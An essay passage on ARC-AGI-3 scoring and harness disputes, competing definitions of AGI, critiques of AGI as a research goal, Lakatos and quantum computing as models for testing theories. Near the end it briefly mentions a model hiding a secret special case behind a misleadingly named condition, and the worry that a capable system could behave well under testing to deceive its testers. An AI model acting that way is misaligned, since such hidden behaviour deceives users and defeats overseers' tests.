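ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player has a few keys and an undo button and can click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published two months earlier, said the new format would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal.

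To score a model on each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25 per cent and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. The foundation weights each level by its number, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

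Counting actions brings the test closer to the theory, because the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. Chollet had proposed in 2019 that a better version would count how much feedback a solver needed. But only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move without affecting its score. The score also still leaves out priors, which include whatever the model learned in training.

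The foundation says humans can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. The human baseline for each level comes only from the people who completed that level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in March, 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then changed its standard of comparison from the second-best human player to the median successful player, and Claude Opus 4.6 led its April table with 0.50 per cent.

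In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that its predecessor had scored 0.43 per cent three months earlier, and that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later in July.

That gain did not fully carry over to Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type, though the Witness results can't establish what Anthropic trained on. One private test is limited evidence, but it does check whether the gain extends beyond ARC-AGI-3.

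### One model and two scores

On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two record scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, both on the semi-private set of 55 games. The scores differed because each run used a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, returns the model's action, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use on the next turn.

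With the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. A person playing under these conditions would forget their train of thought after every move and have to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

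*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the results for each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The title goes too far, because OpenAI had already tried the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol and reported 38.3 per cent, so the adapter could not have produced most of Astra's score without a better model. TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for Sol mixes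 two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. At launch the foundation refused to use them for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. It had good evidence for this policy from a Duke University harness, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

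In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were unacceptable but general settings available to every customer were fair. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

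This settlement seems reasonable, because the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score is arguably better for comparing a model with people, who remembered their own reasoning while they played. Matching people this way was expensive, though. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players less than $18 a game.

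### What the September result meant

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It also includes a statement from Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, that Astra had in effect reached human parity on this benchmark. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened.

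ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks, and the foundation had warned at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Its paper had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as reaching human efficiency across all the private games. Astra's published scores cover only the semi-private half. Those games carry a small risk of leaking because the foundation has to send them to outside companies' models.

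### Replacing a solved test

Models took five years to come near full marks on ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. A sceptic can say that the target moves whenever a machine reaches it, and the foundation's own wording invites this criticism. It wants to measure the gap between AI and human-level AGI, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". On these terms, the tests can show that a model is not AGI but not that it is, because a high score means only that the foundation needs a new test.

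The foundation can fairly answer that it has not changed its definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and that the tests only sample that ability. Chollet had also proposed an interactive format in 2019, and the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved, so it was not simply reacting to defeat. The new version also exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 per cent on both earlier versions and 7.8 per cent on the new version's games, though the test conditions turned out to explain part of that low score.

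Revising the test was sensible, but each revision makes it easier to forget what the previous version was supposed to show. Chollet's 2019 conjecture concerned what a human-level solver of the original puzzles could do. Models now solve nearly all of those puzzles, yet the foundation wrote in 2026 that the models still depended on knowledge of each subject and on answers that a computer can check. If that is right, either the conjecture was wrong or the models used the kind of shortcut Chollet had warned about. Either would count against ARC-AGI-1 as a measure of general intelligence, but not against Chollet's definition of intelligence, because nobody has ever calculated the quantity it describes.

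The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It could make the next version more informative by predicting what a system that passes should be able to do outside the test, and then checking.

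## The objection that AGI is a goal without specified tasks

Chollet could keep replacing his test because he had a definition of AGI. Other researchers define AGI differently, and some critics think this disagreement is a reason to abandon AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The sixteen researchers came from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google. Karnofsky had questioned a single institute, but they addressed the whole field. They wanted AI researchers to choose specific goals and justify them. They did not define AGI, because its contested meaning was part of their argument.

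### How a vague goal spoils experiments

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that keep researchers from setting worthwhile goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each worse. One is the illusion of consensus. Suppose one laboratory uses "AGI" for a machine that outperforms people at most paid work, and another for a machine that learns as efficiently as a child. Both can announce a step towards AGI, although neither would count the other's result as progress.

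Their scientific argument starts from underspecification. If nobody has said exactly what a concept covers, nobody knows which result would count against a claim about it. For example, Fei and colleagues (2022) linked "imagination" to a model's ability to connect particular objects with their wider visual context. An experiment can measure that ability, but it can't measure imagination until somebody says what else an imaginative system should be able to do and what a system without imagination would have done instead.

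A vague goal also blurs the difference between exploring and confirming. A researcher who is exploring looks through results for anything interesting, while one confirming a hypothesis has to state it first and accept that it may fail. Suppose a researcher tries a new system on twenty tasks. It is no better than the old one at any of them, but each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. If the goal is only "more general intelligence", the researcher can present whichever task showed an improvement as the one that mattered.

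Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call another trap "generality debt". They list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and its success on unseen data. A developer who promises generality without choosing among these meanings postpones deciding what the system should do and for whom, and those decisions take more work later.

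They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let users, data annotators and people from other disciplines help choose them. Computing power could go to a wider range of projects. They suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as the overall aim, if researchers still want one.

That aim is at least as vague as AGI. They answer that people have established ways to check whether a technology meets somebody's needs, so researchers can break the aim down into questions with answers. But a supporter of AGI can do the same. Medical researchers share the loose aim of improving health and still run precise trials. A vague aim need not spoil experiments, but it does when researchers use it in place of a hypothesis.

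The paper also doesn't compare how common these faults are in AGI research and in other AI research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that the faults exist elsewhere, and that they "cannot rule out" work that avoids them while keeping AGI as a goal. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin and others had warned that sceptics may treat AGI as a more uniform target than it is.

A good benchmark would not satisfy these critics, because they are asking why anyone should want the ability it measures, and no score can show that. They also doubt that the benefits of ARC outweigh the harm of encouraging companies to chase headlines with top scores.

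### Testing a system that is meant for anything

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The quotation is from the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces. Much of the paper traces the aim of building AGI to eugenics, by way of transhumanism and related movements, but the engineering argument does not depend on that history.

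As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise the argument, a system is hard to test under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment. A lift, by contrast, carries a known load between fixed floors, so an inspector can overload it, cut the power and check that the brakes hold.

Statistics help only if the system's scope is known. Suppose a company tries 3,000 requests and its system handles them all safely. If these are a random sample of what users will ask, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one request in a thousand will go wrong. If nobody knows what users will ask, the company can't draw such a sample, so it can't use this calculation to estimate how safe the system will be in use.

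The argument is right about general guarantees of safety, but an organisation that uses a general system can limit it to specific tasks and test it on those. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise patients' notes can have doctors check its summaries of a sample of real notes. Testers can also look for one specific danger, such as help with making a virus, without listing every legitimate use. These tests work less well when a company offers one model to millions of people for any purpose, because the users choose the tasks after testing is over. Gebru and Torres advise building well-defined and well-scoped systems, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, and this advice is sound at least where a failure could do serious harm.

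### Bennett's artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University defends AGI as "a well established and rigorous field of research". In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), a deliberately provocative survey, he says speculation and hype have turned the term into a Rorschach test. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to plan and perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring with using what it already knows.

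"Scientist" is at least a job, but Bennett does not name an experiment or discovery that would qualify a machine for it. He does give a formal rule for comparing systems, under which A is more adaptable than B if A can complete every task B can, and others besides. The rule avoids the problem of weighting tasks, which troubled benchmark designers such as Rohrer. But it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. If one robot can translate and drive while another can translate and cook, neither is more adaptable. A machine that could do everything a scientist can except handle a pipette would not rank above the scientist either, however many other tasks it could complete.

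Some research in the field does meet the critics' standard for experiments. Under Bennett's theory, an agent should choose the least restrictive rule that still does the job. "Keep the cup upright" restricts a robot less than "grip the handle with the left hand", and also works for a cup without a handle. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic this principle generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than a preference for simple rules. Binary arithmetic is a toy problem, but the experiments compared two stated principles and could have favoured either one. A field can do such careful work and still lack a criterion for reaching its main goal, so Bennett's defence doesn't answer much of the critics' complaint.

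### Levels without a list of tasks

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make the goal measurable. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine earlier definitions and set out six principles for a better one. The first is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. They also wanted to measure progress with tasks that people value in real life, and to count a system's potential even if nobody had put it to use.

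They then graded systems by performance and by whether their abilities were narrow or general. The table lists the levels above zero with the paper's examples. The paper assessed general systems as of September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
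| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A "Competent AGI", the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not list these tasks, and they acknowledge that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard benchmark. Without a list, whether a system qualifies depends on how people divide up the tasks. Suppose a system reaches the required level on six tasks out of ten. If somebody splits one of the failed tasks, say bookkeeping, into four smaller ones that the system also fails, it passes only six out of thirteen, which is less than half.

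The framework also doesn't specify how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the right tasks for comparing machines with people was still "an active area of research". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it instead.

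Morris and colleagues examined one definition that did come with tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues valued having a test attached to a definition but doubted that passing all five would be enough. Anyone who answers the critics by naming tasks faces this difficulty, because a short list can't establish that a system is general, even if an outsider can check each task.

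Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues went further in describing good tasks in the paper that set out DeepMind's framework of March 2026. They said that developers should not have seen the tasks, a third party should check them, and a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education should do them under the same conditions as the machine. But they found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). Under the 2023 levels, a general system had to be able to learn new skills and have other metacognitive abilities. More than two years later, DeepMind still lacked adequate tests of some of these abilities.

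### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave the most specific reply. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 signatories included Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Tallinn, who had discussed MIRI with Karnofsky in 2011.

To make this measurable, they adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces their ten abilities to a human model of sixteen, minus six physical or sensory ones such as touch and smell. Each of the ten counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

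| Ability | What a test might ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, or writing one clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
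| Working memory | Updating a list of digits after a series of operations | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Deciding which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
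| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition of AGI specifies "a large collection of well-scoped tasks" that anyone can mark by hand. This is partly true. Anyone can check whether a system has multiplied 9 by 10 by 11, or recalled what a user told it the day before. Deciding when a system has mastered an ability is harder. The examples are not exhaustive, so passing them does not count as passing the task, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores.

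The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues still comes closer to naming tasks than Bennett's or DeepMind's. Its tasks test whether a system has an ability, and most are not work anyone would pay for. The researchers chose such tasks deliberately because they wanted to measure human-level cognition and leave economic value to others. They also preferred descriptions of tasks to a fixed set of questions, partly because companies can train on the questions.

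The total score is less convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but adding up points lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. If the weakest ability determined the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. These are more useful than the total because they identify particular failures that a developer can try to fix.

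Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already rejected this kind of reply. They doubted that a better definition would stop companies from using the term "AGI" to generate hype, and they objected to the field having a single goal. Hendrycks and colleagues give a much better answer to the complaint that nobody can tell whether a system is an AGI than to the complaint that nobody has shown why the field should want one.

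### What working models changed

In the 2000s Wang and Goertzel had to defend AGI research against the charge that it was fruitless. General-purpose language models have since weakened that objection to the goal of AGI by showing that a machine doesn't have to be narrow to be useful. One model can draft letters, translate, write software and answer legal questions, and millions of people use such models without caring whether they count as AGI.

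The pursuit of AGI doesn't necessarily deserve all the credit. The ethics and technology researcher Joanna Bryson told Scientific American that the term was unfairly dismissive of people with narrower goals, some of whose work later helped advance machine intelligence. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation. Bennett points out that the hardware that made large models possible was originally made for video game graphics.

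The field's success has also given outsiders new reasons to distrust it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is more concrete than most because profits can be checked, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. AI companies now have the money and attention that the field lacked in the 2000s, but researchers argue about whether the companies' claims mean anything.

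In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the goal has been reached. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third. They also turn the charge of irrefutability against sceptics, dismissing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success".

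Chen and colleagues are right that people infer general intelligence in one another from evidence such as olympiad performance. But Mitchell had warned in Scientific American that a machine with a person's test score may not be able to do the other things that person could do. An olympiad is a definite task, but inferring general intelligence from performance on it may be less reliable for machines than for people.

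Others think AGI is still some way off. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of DeepMind's levels still rated the best systems as emerging, and that Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the question, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

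People in this debate disagree about definitions at least as much as about what the models can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under a graded scale like DeepMind's, a profile of abilities like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, or Chollet's measure of learning. This supports the critics' point that people can keep defending a claim about AGI by changing the definition, though one person chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025.

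### Why the older theories gain little

The success of language models supports the goal of building general-purpose machines much more than it supports the older AGI theorists' ideas about how such machines would work. Similarly, aeroplanes showed that powered flight was possible, but not that the inventors who had tried to build machines with flapping wings had the right design.

A success supports a theory if the theory helped to produce it, or predicted it better than rival theories did. Language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Their developers did not build them from the inference rules of Wang's NARS, the interacting components of Goertzel's OpenCog or the proofs of a Gödel machine. Bennett is sympathetic to NARS, to OpenCog's successor Hyperon and to AERA, a system designed to program itself, but he concedes that large-scale training has dominated recent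 history and that these designs only "stand to shine". DeepMind's levels don't take into account how a system works, so they can't be used to support a theory about how it should work.

Hutter probably has the best claim to a share of the credit. He had long argued that learning to predict text well is a step towards intelligence, and language models acquire many of their abilities by predicting text. But interest in predicting text is much older than his theory of AIXI. Shannon was measuring the predictability of English by 1951. Training a language model also doesn't involve weighting every possible program by its length, as AIXI does. Language models are therefore better evidence for the general idea that prediction leads towards intelligence than for Hutter's formula.

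Theorists can also argue that language models are on the wrong path, in which case the models' success does not support the older theories. Bennett writes that large models such as GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because nobody has many examples of something new. Later systems have matched people's efficiency on ARC's unfamiliar games. Bennett can reply that these are hybrids. He had put OpenAI's o3 in that class before those results, because it combines a trained network with structured reasoning, so the reply is not an excuse made up afterwards. But he would need to say which future systems would still count as pure large-scale training, or his prediction about novelty will be as hard to refute as the claims that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize.

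## When asking for a practical problem is a fair test of a theory

If a theory of intelligence fits anything a machine might do, and nobody builds or tests anything differently because of it, outsiders can't tell it from a theory with no content. The best reason to ask a theorist for a concrete problem is that the problem can reveal whether the theory rules anything out, even if nobody would pay to solve it.

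### Lakatos on young theories

This test would be too crude if it rejected a theory as soon as one of its predictions failed. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that good scientists don't work that way. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for another cause, such as an undiscovered planet pulling on it. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, in this case Newton's laws, and extra assumptions that they are willing to change.

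Proposing an undiscovered planet could have been an excuse. Lakatos distinguished excuses from progress by whether they led to new discoveries. In a progressive programme, the theory leads to unexpected facts. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after his death. In a degenerating programme, supporters only adjust the theory to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters explained after the event why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward Russia instead of an advanced industrial country.

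The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives his two conditions for progress in a research programme. Each new version of the theory must predict something that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of these predictions must come true. Lakatos was lenient about the second condition for young programmes, which he thought might need decades to meet it. He also thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as its supporters kept a public record of how it was doing. A young theory can therefore go unconfirmed for a time, but it still needs to make new predictions, because a programme whose new versions predict nothing new is degenerating by definition.

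Nobody needed to know when Halley's comet would return, so Lakatos's standard is very different from Lighthill's, which required a use outside the field. Lakatos's is also less helpful to a funder, because it sets no deadline. Astronomers took nearly three centuries after Copernicus to detect the slight shift in the stars that his theory implied.

Applying Lakatos's standard can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's help, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to explain the rise, and the environmental programme became the stronger one.

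Much AGI theory is mathematics, which doesn't predict observations. Lakatos had a version of his standard for such work, which he applied to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory, but his attempts raised technical problems, the solutions to these raised more, and he ended up writing about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was more interesting. He called the change degenerating if researchers ended up solving less interesting problems or, in extreme cases, only problems they had created themselves. A donor can ask a mathematician whether this has happened in their work without demanding an application.

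### Quantum computing before Shor

The best argument against asking for a practical problem is that a theory may be valuable long before anyone can use it. Quantum computing is a good example, although its history supports the case for pure theory less than it first appears to.

In 1980 the mathematician Yuri Manin pointed out how hard it is for ordinary computers to imitate quantum systems. To describe n particles with two states each, a computer generally has to store 2<sup>n</sup> numbers. That is about a billion numbers for 30 particles, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. In May 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman proposed a computer made of quantum parts, which would only have to grow in proportion to the system it imitated. Preskill (2021) stresses in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that Feynman knew such a machine would be used to simulate nature.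 Feynman had neither the machine nor a proof that it would work. Seth Lloyd supplied the proof in 1996, according to *From Quantum Mechanics to Quantum Software Engineering* (2024).

In 1985 David Deutsch defined a quantum computer exactly and asked whether it might also be better at problems unrelated to quantum physics. For the next nine years, theorists answered with problems that nobody needed to solve. One of them, from Daniel Simon, is to find the secret pattern of bits used by a black box. The box takes a string of n bits and returns a label, and two different strings get the same label only if flipping the bits marked in the pattern turns one into the other. With three bits and the pattern 110, for example, 000 and 110 share a label, and so do 001 and 111.

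An ordinary computer can do little better than try strings until two labels match, which takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> attempts. For 100 bits, that is about a quadrillion attempts, while a quantum computer needs about a hundred. Simon proved that no ordinary program can close this gap, even one that makes random guesses.

A leading computer science conference rejected Simon's paper, although Peter Shor of Bell Labs, who was on the committee, had argued for accepting it. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls that he had found an earlier problem of this kind "rather contrived" and had been looking for a real one. Simon's method found a hidden period, the interval after which something repeats. Shor knew that the discrete logarithm, a famous problem in cryptography, also involved a period. He solved it in April 1994 and found a way to factor large numbers later that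 week.

The number 15 shows how a period helps with factoring. The powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the remainders repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Nobody knows how to find the period for a number with several hundred digits in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it, and could therefore break much of the encryption used on the internet.

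Before 1994, quantum theorists could give sceptics an exact description of a quantum computer, based on physics that experimenters had been testing for decades. They could also give proofs, which any competent mathematician could check, that it would need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer on certain problems. Those problems had no practical use. The advantage is less certain for factoring, which is useful, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly.

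The exact description also helped the sceptics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, objected that a computation of a billion steps would require each step to be accurate to one part in a billion, which experimenters considered impossible. Ordinary computers can guard against errors by keeping spare copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. In 1995 Shor found a way to spread one quantum bit over nine without copying it, so the computer could repair an error in any one of them. Because both the proposal and Landauer's objection were precise, theorists could answer him with a theorem, and by the end of 1996 they had proved that long computations were possible if errors were rare enough and not too strongly correlated.

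A funder who insisted on a working application in 1990 would have rejected quantum computing research. A funder who supported it would have needed a lot of patience, since Preskill wrote in 2021 that quantum computers were "not very useful yet". But theorists should still think about applications. Feynman named one at the start, and Shor found another because he was not satisfied with contrived problems.

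### Theories that nobody remembers

Anyone who cites quantum computing in defence of an unproven theory also faces a selection problem. People remember theories that eventually found a use and forget most of those that never did. Suppose 200 theories in some period had no known application, and four later turned out to be valuable. A history of just those four would show the sceptics wrong every time. But a funder at the time, who could not know which four would succeed, would have had a 2 per cent chance of picking a valuable one at random.

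To judge the request, the funder needs to compare the 2 per cent success rate of theories without an early application with the rate for theories that had one. If the second rate was 20 per cent, asking for an application was a good way to choose, but if it was also 2 per cent, asking was a waste of time. Nobody seems to have counted this for theories of intelligence. Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" can't supply these rates, because it is one more success story.

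The selection problem can also mislead critics. Some forgotten theories may be missing from the list of successes only because nobody supported them for long enough.

### When the task becomes a target

The danger behind Johnston's comparison with exams is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Benchmarks can break down in the same way.

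Suppose a reasoning benchmark has 100 questions with four possible answers each, and its writers accidentally made the correct answer the longest one in 80 of them. A system that can work out 60 answers and guesses the other 40 will score about 70. A system that can't reason but always picks the longest answer will score 80. The score was a reasonable guide to reasoning as long as no system used answer length. Once there is a prize for the highest score, developers or their training procedures are likely to find the shortcut, and the worse reasoner wins. On new questions with answers of equal length, the same two systems would score about 70 and 25.

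Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if they allow the same shortcut as the public ones. A critic needs fresh questions from someone else, or a comparison that would expose the shortcut.

A shortcut matters less when people want the task done for its own sake. A bank that needs a machine to read cheques won't mind how the machine does it, as long as it keeps working on the cheques customers write. Real applications are therefore harder to game than benchmarks, but solving one may reveal very little about a theory of intelligence.

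### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022 that, in his experience, a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. Researchers with neither can't find out when they have taken a wrong turn, and may end up working on whatever their leaders consider important. Quantum computing had the mathematics before it had useful machines. Research on giving AI the right goals seemed to him to have had neither until systems such as GPT-3 gave people something to experiment on. This was his explanation for keeping AI safety at a distance for more than fifteen years before he announced in *OpenAI!*, in June 2022, that he would spend a year working on it at OpenAI.

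In an interview with Filan (2023), Aaronson said that experiments and mathematics are both external checks that can show researchers when they are wrong. He said that people who have neither for a whole problem should look for a part of it where they have at least one. He gave string theory as an example of a field with neither. Filan pointed out that parts of string theory have exact mathematics, and Aaronson agreed that physicists had achieved a surprising amount by studying such parts.

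This rule is much easier for theorists to meet than a demand for products, but it may be too easy to meet with mathematics. A proof can be correct even though its definitions have little to do with the original problem. Carnap was careful and precise, so his work would probably pass Aaronson's test and fail Lakatos's. MIRI also had theorems by 2016, but Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted their relevance more than their correctness. Quantum theorists had less trouble with relevance because experiments had already confirmed the physics behind their definitions. AGI theorists usually have to argue separately that their definitions describe intelligence.

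Experiments have a similar weakness. Filan asked whether work on existing systems would help with later ones that could anticipate what researchers were trying to do and deceive them. Aaronson expected deception to develop gradually, with clumsy attempts first. For example, someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it hid the trick behind a condition called "not five" that actually meant five. He agreed that people would probably be doomed if a skilled deceiver appeared without any such warning, but he found that less plausible. He had also argued in the lecture that researchers should concentrate on situations where they can learn from experience. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it doesn't make those situations more likely.

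Karnofsky had once asked MIRI for tangible results. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he explained that a capable system with bad aims might behave well during tests to deceive its testers. He borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, but dishonest candidates can pass any test the child thinks of.

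Aaronson's rule also doesn't test whether a claim is true. In the lecture he recalled dismissing the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted from graphs of computing power that greater scale would lead to human-level AI. Aaronson had thought Kurzweil had no reason to believe this, but in 2022 he conceded that Kurzweil had been "way more right than most of us expected". A forecast can be roughly right without giving researchers anything they can work on or test.

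In a postscript to the June announcement, Aaronson defended waiting until a subject has a path into the scientific mainstream. He could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against mainstream opposition. This argument has the selection problem too, because its strength depends on how many programmes faced such opposition and how often programmes that didn't face it failed. He admitted he might have a self-serving bias.

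### Four questions about a request

These arguments suggest four questions for judging a request for a concrete problem:

- Have both sides fixed the task in advance? If not, the theorist can pick a task after seeing the results, and the critic can ask for a harder one.
- Could the theory fail the task? Failure has to count against something that the theorist really claims.
- Would the theory do the work in the solution? A shortcut, better data or good engineering might succeed without it.
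- Will the critic accept a mathematical result as an answer? A proof may be the best evidence available for years, although someone still has to show that its definitions fit the problem.

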